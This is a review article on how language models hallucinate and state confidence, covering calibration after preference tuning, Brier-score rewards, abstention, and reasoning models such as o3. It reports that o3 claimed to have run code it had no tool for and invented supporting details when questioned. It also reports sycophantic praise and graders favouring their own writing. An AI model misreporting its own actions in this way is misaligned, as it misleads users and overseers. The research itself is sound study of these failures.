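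For each finding, they fitted a trend to the results by release date and estimated how much of the original effect remained by 30 September 2026, on a scale where 1 means the effect is as strong as in the original paper and 0 means it has gone. They classified a finding as expired if the estimate was 0.2 or less.

| Verdict | Findings | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | 44% | Inventing citations; miscounting letters |
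| Weakened | 17 | 34% | Inventing names of software packages; hallucinating in specialised fields |
| Persists | 8 | 16% | Mostly preferences and judgements |
| Strengthened | 3 | 6% | Praising what the user prefers |

Queen and Zou note that a finding can expire while the effect remains strong in some individual models. If the measure for citations is the share that are fake, a fitted rate of up to 11% would count as expired, because that is a fifth of 55%.

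Besides the praise, a form of sycophancy, two other behaviours had become stronger. Models that grade text favoured their own writing more, and models asked for random numbers spread them less evenly. Some failures disappeared quickly. Models stopped overcomplicating simple arithmetic about a month and a half after a paper described the habit, according to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which relays a report in the journal Nature. Findings that no longer held had taken about 16 months on average to expire.

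The Stanford work appeared on a website in November 2026 without peer review. In a commentary, *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, Turner (2026) argued that the results would probably have been out of date after months of review. That is a fair reason to publish quickly, but other researchers still need to check the trend lines and the individual tests.

The choice of findings may also exaggerate the decline. Papers attract attention when they report striking failures, and a failure that is extreme in one model will often be milder in the next, even if models in general have not improved. Developers also read these papers, and may have trained their models on well-known examples, such as counting the letters in "strawberry", without removing the underlying weakness. Something similar may have happened with hallucination, since models seldom invent citations in literature reviews but still invent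 package names and specialised facts.

The near disappearance of fake citations seems to conflict with *HalluHard*, where the references for 39% of Claude Opus 4.5's research claims failed without search. Queen and Zou used newer models, which probably explains part of the difference. The tasks also differ, since a model writing a short literature review can choose well-known works, whereas *HalluHard* requires a source for each detailed claim. Checking that a cited work exists, as Walters and Wilder did, does not show whether it supports the sentence that cites it.

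Invented references still appear in published work. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, conservatively estimated that scientific papers from 2025 contained 146,932 of them. According to UA.News, Maxim Topaz, a medical AI researcher at Columbia University, said the rise since 2023 probably comes from wider use of language models, including older ones.

### Graders and ageing tests

People cannot check every claim in thousands of long answers, so all these tests depend partly on a grading model, whose mistakes matter most when error rates are low. Suppose a grader finds every real hallucination but also wrongly flags 2% of good summaries. If a model's true hallucination rate were 0.6%, its measured rate would be about 2.6%, and most of the flagged summaries would be good ones. If the true rate were 12%, the measured rate would be about 13.8%, a much smaller relative error.

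Vectara, which sells HHEM and so has an interest in the result, reported that an earlier version was more than 30% better than GPT-4 at finding hallucinations in RAGTruth, a collection of model answers. This comparison used the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged answers that are faulty with the share of faulty answers that the grader flags. Vectara also got significantly different results for GPT-4 than the RAGTruth paper did, despite using the same instructions, which shows why scores may not be comparable after a change of grader.

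The stronger self-preference that Queen and Zou found is another reason for caution when the grader and the tested model come from the same developer, as when GPT-5-mini grades GPT-5's programming answers. The risk is probably smaller when the grader checks whether a function exists than when it judges which of two texts is better.

Reference answers can also become outdated. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, studied how fixed tests fall behind current models and facts. If an official has left office since researchers wrote the test, a model with newer training data may correctly name the successor but be marked wrong, which hides progress.

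Replacing a test that has become too easy can also hide progress. When Vectara moved its leaderboard to harder articles, the best rate rose from about 0.6% to 3.3%, and a reader who saw only those figures might conclude that hallucination had become five times as common. But keeping the old test, with its 1,000 relatively easy articles, could have suggested that the problem was nearly solved when many leading models still failed on more than a tenth of the harder ones.

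New tests also tend to start with high error rates because their creators look for tasks that current models often get wrong. *HalluHard* covers specialised fields and requires detailed claims with sources, so Claude Opus 4.5's 30% does not show how often the model is wrong in ordinary conversation.

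## Calibration before and after preference tuning

A wrong answer does less harm if the model gives it low confidence and users have good reason to trust that confidence. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic found that base models could often estimate how likely they were to be right. Later tests showed that preference tuning often made these estimates worse. Most people use only tuned models, so it matters whether tuning destroys the information about how likely an answer is to be right or just makes it harder to extract.

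### What base models could estimate in 2022

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues tested four base models with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters. They asked multiple-choice questions such as "Who was the first president of the United States?", with the options (A) Barack Obama, (B) George Washington and (C) Michael Jackson. They compared the probability a model gave each option with how often options given that probability were correct. The questions came from BIG Bench, a large collection of tests, and other sets such as MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects.

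The largest models were well calibrated. Calibration improved with size in almost all cases, and with a few solved examples in the prompt. The format mattered because a lettered option is a single token, and calibration was worse when the models had to write out the chosen answer in full. In the lettered format, larger models did not do worse on TruthfulQA than smaller ones, although they had in the 2021 experiments.

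On these multiple-choice questions, a model only has to compare the listed options. Kadavath and colleagues therefore replaced the last option with "none of the above", so that the model also had to judge whether any of the others was right. Accuracy on MMLU fell sharply and calibration became much worse. Even the largest model chose the new option too rarely, and showing it 20 solved examples did not help.

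They also asked each model to answer a question and then estimate the probability that its answer was true. Without solved examples, this estimate was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With examples, it was reasonably well calibrated, and answers that the largest model rated above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers overall. Showing the model five of its own attempts at the question also helped, mainly when the answers were short.

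The researchers also trained the models to predict from the question alone whether they would answer it correctly. Each model answered every training question 30 times, and the share of correct answers was the training target. On new trivia questions, the largest model's predictions were very well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864. The predictions also depended on documents in the prompt. The model gave itself an 18% chance of knowing which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, but 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame.

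This ability carried over only partly to other tasks. After training on trivia alone, the largest model's AUROC was 0.928 on arithmetic but only 0.606 on a story-completion test, not far above chance. Its estimates on new tasks were often badly calibrated, and most were too low. Adding story completion and other tasks to the training raised the AUROC for story completion to 0.853.

A model trained in this way might simply learn which questions are hard for any model. To check, the researchers compared two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text. The first gave itself an average 46% chance of answering correctly on the questions that only it got right, and 41% on those that only the second got right. The second gave itself 48% on the questions that only it got right, and 41% on those that only the first got right. These differences are small, so the estimates probably reflected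 mostly the difficulty of the question and only slightly what the particular model knew.

### How tuning changes the probabilities

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 made this loss of calibration on multiple-choice questions widely known in 2023. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites that report and notes that calibration can worsen even when accuracy improves.

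Researchers usually show such results by plotting the share of correct answers against the model's confidence. A perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal, and an overconfident one falls below it. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were correct 93% of the time, while those to which GPT-3.5 gave a similar probability were correct only 55% of the time. This compares two generations of models, not two stages of training. A newer model can be much better calibrated than an older one even if tuning has made it worse calibrated than its own base model.

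Preference tuning can harm calibration because it rewards something different from text prediction. Suppose a model faces many questions with two options and has the same evidence for each question. Option A is right for 70% of the questions and option B for the rest. In text prediction, the penalty for each question is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right option. The average penalty is lowest, at 0.61, when the model gives A a probability of exactly 70%. If the model raises this to 95%, the penalty falls slightly when A is right but rises much more when B is right, and the average increases to 0.93.

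Now suppose that training gives the model 1 point for choosing the right option and nothing for the wrong one. If q is the probability that it chooses A, its average score is:

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

If a model chooses answer A with probability q, and A is right in 70% of cases and B in the other 30%, the model's expected accuracy is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q). This is 0.58 when q is 70% and 0.70 when q is 100%, so the model scores best by always choosing A. It then gets more answers right than it did at 70%, but its probability of 100% no longer reflects the 30% of cases in which A is wrong. Preference tuning has a similar effect when it consistently rewards one answer over another. Many developers also penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point, which limits the effect.

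Text prediction can also calibrate a model's confidence in answers of several words, which is more surprising because training scores each token, not the meaning of the whole answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. If a base model is 70% confident in its answers to a group of questions but gets only 60% of them right, it would predict text better by slightly lowering the probability of every wording of its most probable answer to each question.

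The Apple researchers prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would improve its predictions. They then assume that training finds any such adjustment that is easy to learn. Making the adjustment requires changing the probability of the first token, so before writing anything, the model needs some estimate of the answer it will reach. That estimate is easy to make for the capital of France but hard for a long calculation. The theory therefore predicts good calibration in base models that answer directly, but gives no reason to expect it after preference tuning or when a model works through a problem before answering. Parts of the argument still lack a formal proof.

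### Reward models that prefer confident answers

Preference tuning can also raise the confidence that a model states in words. In the usual form of RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which one they prefer. This model then scores the assistant's answers during training.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether stated confidence affects the scores reward models give, by adding confidence ratings to pairs of good and bad answers. In one test, the reward models compared two copies of the same answer, one with a confidence of 7 to 10 out of 10 and the other with 0 to 3. They consistently preferred the more confident copy, even when the answer was a bad one. In another test, the good answer had the low confidence and the bad answer the high one. The reward models then chose the bad answer much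 more often than they had without confidence ratings.

The data used to train reward models seldom include explicit confidence scores, so the models have little chance to learn when high confidence deserves a reward. It is less clear why they favor high scores over low ones. People may prefer answers that sound sure, but the experiment tested only reward models.

Leng and colleagues compared two open models with their preference-tuned versions on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The models' stated confidence was spread across the scale before tuning and mostly near the top afterwards. One of the tuned models had learned from a reward model. The other was trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, so the problem also occurs without one.

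### Whether the information survives tuning

Some experiments suggest that a tuned model still has useful information about its own reliability. An RLHF model tested by Kadavath and colleagues seemed badly miscalibrated, but a simple correction called temperature scaling largely fixed this on three tests. It raises each option's probability to the power 1 ÷ T, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The researchers set T at 2.5 for all three tests. For a question with two options, this turns 99% into about 86%, and 95% into about 76%.

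Temperature scaling cannot add knowledge or change which option a model ranks first, so the tuned model had apparently kept much of the information and exaggerated its probabilities. However, the paper warns that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that temperature scaling cannot repair.

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and other tuned models on three sets of questions. The confidence the models stated as a percentage was usually better calibrated than the probabilities they assigned to their answers, often with about half the expected calibration error.

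This result is compatible with the finding that tuning inflates stated confidence, because the two studies made different comparisons. Tian and colleagues compared two measures of confidence in tuned models, while Leng and colleagues compared stated confidence before and after tuning. Tuning may worsen the calibration of stated confidence but worsen that of the underlying probabilities more.

Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence in a third way, by asking a model each question 50 times and grouping the answers by meaning. If 35 of the answers meant "Paris", the model's confidence in Paris was 70%. They ran more than 650 tests on open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions.

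Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a single word or a full sentence. Small models were about as well calibrated as large ones, whereas in the 2022 results on multiple-choice questions, calibration improved with size. A base model may therefore not need to know much to have a realistic spread of answers, because it can be unsure about most questions and still be well calibrated.

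Many of the tuned models were overconfident. To find out which stage of training caused this, the researchers compared three versions of the open model Mistral 7B. The base version and a version trained to copy example answers were both fairly well calibrated, but a version that had also gone through direct preference optimization (DPO) was much worse. This fits the theory, because copying examples is still a form of text prediction. In this model family, at least, most of the loss of calibration came from preference training, not from learning to follow instructions.

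Asking a preference-tuned model the same question many times may reveal little about how reliable its answer is. If it gives the same wrong answer in 48 of 50 attempts, its confidence by this measure is 96%. Changing the wording may reveal more. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) reports that the chat version of Meta's Llama 2 was more sensitive to a question's phrasing than the base version. The chat format may also raise confidence, since *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites evidence that tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when the user supplies it.

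Step-by-step reasoning, by contrast, made base models underconfident on mathematics problems. If 30 of 50 attempts reach the right answer and the other 20 reach various wrong ones, the most common answer is right, but the model's confidence in it is only 60%. The most common answer can therefore be reliable even when agreement between attempts is low.

A developer that still has the base model can use it to correct the assistant's confidence. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) proposes a way to do this without changing the models' parameters. The paper also warns that better calibration may lead users to trust answers that are still wrong.

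### Rewarding accurate confidence

Other researchers have tried to prevent the problem by changing what training rewards. Leng and colleagues tested two methods. In the first, they retrained the reward model to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. In the second, they kept the reward model but adjusted its scores:

New reward = r + 2 × (r − average) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the reward for the answer without its confidence score, the average is a running average of recent rewards, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the average is 1.0 and an answer earns 1.4. Stating 90% confidence raises its reward to 1.72, while stating 10% lowers it to 1.08. If the answer earns only 0.6, stating 90% lowers its reward to 0.28, while stating 10% raises it to 0.92.

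Both methods gave lower calibration error than ordinary preference tuning, with similar or better accuracy. On a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the first method cut a Llama 3 model's calibration error by 6.44 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points. But both methods rely on the preference data or the reward model to decide which answers are good, without checking the facts, so they could train a model to be confident in falsehoods that people tend to prefer or the reward model tends to score highly.

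When the correct answer is known, training can use it directly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give both an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is:

Reward = c − (q − c)²

The squared term is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have used since 1950. A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, a wrong one with the same confidence earns −0.81, and a wrong one with 10% confidence earns −0.01.

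To see why accurate confidence earns the most, let p be the true probability that the answer is right. The average reward is then:

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q equals p, and any other stated confidence lowers the average reward. For example, if a model has a 60% chance of being right, its average reward is 0.36 if it states 60% confidence, 0.27 if it states 30% and 0.20 if it states 100%. When the model states its confidence accurately, its average reward is p², which rises with p, so it gets the highest average reward by also choosing the answer most likely to be right.

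Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score of 0 by giving an obviously wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. Replacing the Brier penalty with a logarithmic one, like that used in text prediction, would also reward deliberately wrong answers, because a logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the 0 earned by a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. The Brier penalty prevents this because it never exceeds 1.

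This reward does not teach a model to decline. An answer with a 10% chance of being right still earns 0.01 on average if the model states its low confidence, so the model gains slightly by guessing. A user or a separate program would then have to decide which answers to discard.

Damani and colleagues tried the method on Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model from Alibaba. They trained it on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the questions could not always be answered with certainty. They compared the resulting model with one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only right answers, and tested the models on six other question sets.

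| Model | Accuracy, training task | Calibration error, training task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| With the Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The new reward greatly reduced the calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the calibration error was 37% on the training task and 46% on the others. These figures match the model's share of wrong answers, as expected from a model that always states 100% confidence. The model's AUROC was 0.50, so its stated confidence did not help separate right answers from wrong ones. With the Brier penalty, the AUROC was 0.69 on the training task and 0.68 on the others.

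The base model did badly too, although other experiments had found base models well calibrated. Those experiments used token probabilities or repeated answers, whereas this one used percentages that the model stated. A base model has had little training in following instructions and may not be able to turn its uncertainty into a sensible number.

After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model's token probabilities still gave some information about how reliable its answers were. On the training task, the average token probability of an answer had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than the new method's stated confidence. The probabilities were much too high, with a calibration error of 0.36, but they ranked the answers fairly well. On mathematics problems the AUROC was only 0.52, close to chance, so this measure cannot be relied on for every task.

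After ordinary reinforcement learning, asking the model to discuss its uncertainty before stating a confidence figure reduced the calibration error on the training task only from 0.37 to 0.34. A model trained with the Brier penalty had an error of 0.09 even without the discussion, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

An error of 0.21 on other tasks is still high. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be right. The experiment used one fairly small model and questions whose answers a program or another model could check, so it doesn't show whether the method works as well for long answers or advice.

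### Different results from newer open models

Studies of open models disagree on whether tuning makes calibration worse. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) compared four training methods and found the worst calibration in models trained with DPO. Further training designed to restore calibration gave the lowest error. This agrees with the results for Mistral 7B.

However, *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) reported the opposite for Qwen3, a newer family of open models from Alibaba. The tuned versions had lower calibration error than the base versions and were better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This held for all three methods of measuring confidence and across model sizes.

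Part of the explanation may be that assistants are better at following instructions, including requests to state their confidence. If tuning also makes an overconfident model more accurate, its calibration error will fall even if its confidence stays the same. But this alone would not make it better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Developers also use different data and rewards at this stage, so models probably don't all change in the same way. Preference tuning often seems to harm calibration, but it doesn't have to.

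### Stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam

Comparing stages of training requires access to both the base model and the assistant, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally offer the public only the finished versions of their leading models. For these models, the most widely cited calibration figures come from a difficult exam on which each model states its confidence.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 2,500 questions, on subjects from mathematics to the humanities, because leading models were close to perfect scores on many older ones. Scale Labs publishes a leaderboard for the exam that ranks models by accuracy and also reports a calibration error based on their stated confidence.

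The leaderboard uses the root mean square (RMS) calibration error, which squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, averages the squares and takes the square root. Large gaps therefore count for more than they do in the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps without squaring them. If half of a model's answers fall in bins with a gap of 0.10 and the other half in bins with no gap, the expected calibration error is 0.05 and the RMS error is about 0.07.

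According to Kalai and colleagues, most models had calibration errors above 70% in September 2025. The next table gives later figures from Scale AI, reproduced in two versions of Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam*, one with data from February 2026 and one with data from May. The last column, calculated from the accuracy, shows the error a model would have if it stated 100% confidence in every answer.

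| Model | Date of data | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | February 2026 | 5.7% | 83% | 94% |
| GPT-5 Pro | February 2026 | 31.6% | 49% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 34.4% | 46% | 66% |
| Kimi K2.5 | May 2026 | 24.4% | 67% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | May 2026 | 36.2% | 47% | 64% |
| Muse Spark | May 2026 | 40.6% | 50% | 59% |
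| GPT-5.4 Pro | May 2026 | 44.3% | 38% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | May 2026 | 46.4% | 51% | 54% |

The best models of 2026 had much lower calibration errors than most models of the previous year, but greater accuracy may explain much of the improvement. Between GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, calibration error fell by 11 points while accuracy rose by almost 13. With the same gain in accuracy, a model that always stated 100% confidence would have reduced its calibration error by about as much without getting any better at judging its own answers. Claude Opus 4.7 was slightly more accurate than Opus 4.6, but its calibration error was a point higher.

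Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest accuracy in the table, but its calibration error was close to that of a model that was always certain. On AA-Omniscience, it declined far more questions than its predecessor. The tests differ, but the results suggest that a model can learn to decline more often without learning to state lower confidence when it answers.

These figures probably overstate how overconfident the models are in ordinary use. A model that is well calibrated on a broad set of questions can look overconfident when researchers keep mainly the questions that models tend to get wrong. Its accuracy will be lower on those questions, but it may state the same confidence.

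Errors in the answer key can have the same effect, because a model that confidently gives the right answer is then marked wrong. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that about 30% of the exam's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. The exam's creators partly confirmed this and planned to keep revising the exam. *HLE-Verified* (2026) offers a corrected version.

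Calibration error on the exam is also a poor measure of hallucination, as Kalai and colleagues point out, because a well-calibrated model can still give many wrong answers. The exam also cannot show how much of a model's overconfidence comes from preference tuning. That would require testing the base versions of GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same questions with the same measure of confidence, and outside researchers cannot freely test those versions.

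## Reasoning models: why some invented more, and what followed

Jensen Huang suggested in 2024 that longer "thinking" might give better answers, and reasoning models did improve quickly at mathematics and programming. But in April 2025, OpenAI reported that its new reasoning model, o3, hallucinated about twice as often as its predecessor, o1, on questions about people.

### The o3 and o4-mini results

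OpenAI (2025) published the figures in a system card, a document that describes a model's safety tests. PersonQA, one of the company's own tests, checks a model's answers about people against publicly available facts. OpenAI also ran SimpleQA. The next table shows the results for o3, the smaller o4-mini and the older o1. The last column is 100 minus the percentages of right and wrong answers.

| Test | Model | Right, per 100 | Wrong, per 100 | Remainder |
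|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o1 | 47 | 16 | 37 |
| PersonQA | o3 | 59 | 33 | 8 |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 36 | 48 | 16 |
| SimpleQA | o1 | 47 | 44 | 9 |
| SimpleQA | o3 | 49 | 51 | 0 |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 20 | 79 | 1 |

o3 declined far fewer PersonQA questions than o1, but the exact shares depend on how OpenAI calculated its "hallucination rate", which the system card does not specify. If the rate is a share of all questions, as the table assumes, o1 declined about 37% and o3 about 8%. If it is a share of the questions attempted, o1 declined about 44% and o3 about 12%.

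On the first reading, o3 answered 29 more questions per 100 than o1, getting 12 more right and 17 more wrong. Its conditional hallucination rate was 80%, compared with 30% for o1, but its net score (right answers minus wrong ones) was only five points lower, at 26 compared with 31. If each wrong answer cancelled half a point instead of a full point, o3 would lead by about 43 to 39.

OpenAI explained that o3 makes "more claims overall", both accurate and inaccurate, and said the cause needed more research. On a short-answer test, making more claims mostly means attempting more questions. In a long answer, it can also mean adding more details, any of which may be wrong.

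OpenAI pointed to o4-mini's small size, since smaller models know less about the world. This explains why o4-mini got fewer questions right than o1, but not why it also declined fewer. An earlier small reasoning model from OpenAI, o3-mini, had a hallucination rate of only 14.8% on PersonQA, so neither small size nor reasoning was enough to produce o4-mini's 48%.

Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, doubted that the PersonQA score deserved dozens of headlines. He noted that OpenAI seemed to have published no further details of the test, so outsiders cannot easily check the result. On SimpleQA, whose questions are public, the hallucination rate rose much less, from 44% to 51%.

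### Program runs that never happened

In the same month, the research laboratory Transluce described a different problem in a pre-release version of o3. Its researchers and their automated agents held many conversations with the model and looked for claims about actions it could not have taken. o3 often claimed to have run a program, though it had no tool for running code. When users questioned the result, it gave more invented details to support the claim. In one case, it claimed to have done the work on a laptop outside ChatGPT.

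Transluce found similar inventions in other OpenAI models, more often in the reasoning models than in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Its researchers were searching for such cases, so their conversations do not show how often ordinary users encountered them. PersonQA would not detect these inventions, because a model can answer many questions about people correctly and still invent an account of its own work.

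One cause Transluce proposed is specific to reasoning models. o3 writes its intermediate steps in a separate text, which is no longer in its input in later turns. If a user then asks how it reached an answer, the model has no record of those steps. It can answer that it has no record or make up a plausible account. Researchers could test this explanation by keeping the earlier reasoning in the input and asking the same follow-up questions.

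Transluce also suspected that the way developers reward reasoning models contributed to their inventions. A program that checks only the final answer does not detect whether the model has described its work truthfully.

### Training on problems that always have an answer

Checking only the final answer also affects how often a model declines to answer. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) studied a common kind of reinforcement learning in which a program compares the model's answer with a known solution. A right answer scores 1, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" scores 0. Guessing therefore never scores lower than declining, as on the public tests that Kalai and colleagues criticised, but here the score is used to train the model.

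The problems also usually have solutions, so the model gets little practice at noticing that information is missing. In one problem that Song and colleagues altered, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard and erases one. The remaining numbers average 35 and 7/17, and the model has to find the erased number. In the original problem, the numbers start at 1, so the answer is 7. The altered version leaves out the starting number, so the answer could also be 37, if the numbers run from 27 to 44. A model with ordinary training assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

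The researchers trained four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition problems. They told the models to reply "I don't know" when they did not know the answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. The other models also declined less often after training, although none had declined many to begin with.

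Song and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and gave 1 point for declining to answer those. The next table compares training on this mixture with ordinary training. The factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, have no known answer.

| Model | Unanswerable word problems declined | Unanswerable factual questions declined | Accuracy on grade-school mathematics |
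|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% |

The smallest model improved little until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training. Raising the share to 50% lowered Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on answerable problems to about 45%, from about 55% with ordinary training.

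The reward helps to explain this trade-off. Let s be the probability that a problem is unanswerable, given what the model can detect, and p the probability of a right answer if it is answerable. Answering earns (1 − s) × p on average, and declining earns s. If half the problems are unanswerable and the model cannot tell which, declining everything earns 0.5 on average and answering earns at most that. If only 10% are unanswerable, declining everything is better only when p is below about 0.11, so a reasonably capable model has to learn to recognise the unanswerable problems to gain from declining.

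The experiment is strong evidence about these models because the researchers changed the training problems and kept the rest of the method the same. It is weaker evidence about questions that have an answer the model does not know. A question about someone's birthday, for example, clearly has an answer, so s is zero and the reward still favours a guess. All the answerable test questions were mathematical, so the results do not show whether a model that declined 99% of the unanswerable factual questions would also decline ordinary factual questions it could answer.

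### Doubts in the reasoning, certainty in the answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a much broader test, found a similar problem. It contains 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that a model should not answer definitively. Some rest on a false premise or have no known answer, and others leave out a necessary detail. For example, a user may ask how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram without stating the dog's weight. A model that asks for the weight counts as abstaining.

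The researchers compared two open reasoning models with the assistants their developers had built them from. The reasoning models solved problems better, but their rate of correct abstention was 24% lower on average. The rate fell even in mathematics and science, and the models often made up the missing information.

One of the two, a version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained, learned to reason by copying text from the larger model R1. Its training included no reinforcement learning, so rewards cannot directly explain the change. To study rewards, Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, a series of open models with a published version from each stage of training. Abstention mostly improved when the models learned from example answers and from preferences, then got worse during reinforcement learning on answers that a program could check. This is consistent with the results from Song and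 colleagues.

Questions with missing details were an exception. The models already abstained much less often on these after learning from examples, possibly because few of the examples lacked necessary information. A developer could therefore damage a model's ability to abstain before reinforcement learning begins.

More reasoning did not solve the problem. The researchers limited the reasoning of s1.1, one of the two models, to between 512 and 4,096 tokens. With more tokens, accuracy rose, but abstention stayed about the same on one set of mathematics problems and fell on another. They saw the same trend in the DeepSeek model but mixed results when they changed the effort setting of OpenAI's o1.

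The reasoning text often contained doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reported that reasoning models internally registered whether a problem was solvable but did not tell the user when it was not. The models may therefore have learned to give an answer whatever their reasoning contained. Instructions on when to abstain helped both reasoning models and ordinary assistants, although Kirichenko and colleagues doubted that instructions alone would fix the problem.

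These comparisons depend on a small grading model, which agreed with human labels 88% of the time. That is accurate enough to detect a large change, but small differences between models could come from the grader's errors.

### Different recipes, different accuracy

These experiments suggested that training for reasoning can increase hallucination, but DeepSeek had reported that R1 did better on SimpleQA than the model it came from. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* that the results disagreed because of which training stages were combined and in what order. They compared reasoning models with earlier or non-reasoning versions on SimpleQA and on TriviaQA, an easier set of factual questions.

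| Training for reasoning | Models compared | SimpleQA accuracy | TriviaQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| Examples, then reinforcement learning | GLM-4-32B-Base → GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4% → 9.0% | 68.1% → 70.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only | Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
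| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-Base → MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
| Examples only | Llama-3.3-70B → DeepSeek's reasoning version | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |
| Examples only | Llama-3.1-8B → DeepSeek's reasoning version | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |

All four models trained with both stages improved on both tests, while the others became less accurate on at least one. Skipping a stage therefore seems risky, but Yao and colleagues tested finished models whose developers had used different data, so the number of stages may not be the only cause.

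They also treated lower accuracy as more hallucination and did not count abstentions, so their results do not answer the question raised by the PersonQA results. By their measure, o3 would have looked better than o1, because it got more PersonQA questions right.

Some of the lost accuracy came from faults other than invented facts. One model repeated the same supposed line from a television series until it ran out of space, without giving an answer. Another settled on the musician Freddie Keppard in its reasoning but named Fred Hager in its answer. DeepMath-Zero, which had only reinforcement learning, repeated a flawed line of thought in 17.8% of its wrong SimpleQA outputs, compared with 5.6% for GLM-4-Z1-32B, which had both stages.

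Yao and colleagues also tested whether models with incomplete training had lost internal information about their reliability. They trained probes to predict from a model's internal activity whether it would answer correctly, and reported lower scores for these models. But nine of the ten probe scores are identical to the models' TriviaQA accuracies, so the scores are poor evidence that the information was lost.

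As of January 2026, the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* still described the effect of complete training as disputed. Separating accuracy from abstention makes the disagreement easier to understand. Writing out intermediate steps may help a model recall facts, but the reward trains it to answer even when it has not recalled them.

### Better estimates of confidence

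A model that answers too readily could still warn users by stating low confidence. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested six reasoning models on six sets of questions and asked each model to choose one of ten confidence levels. In 33 of the 36 comparisons with ordinary assistants, the reasoning models were better calibrated on every measure.

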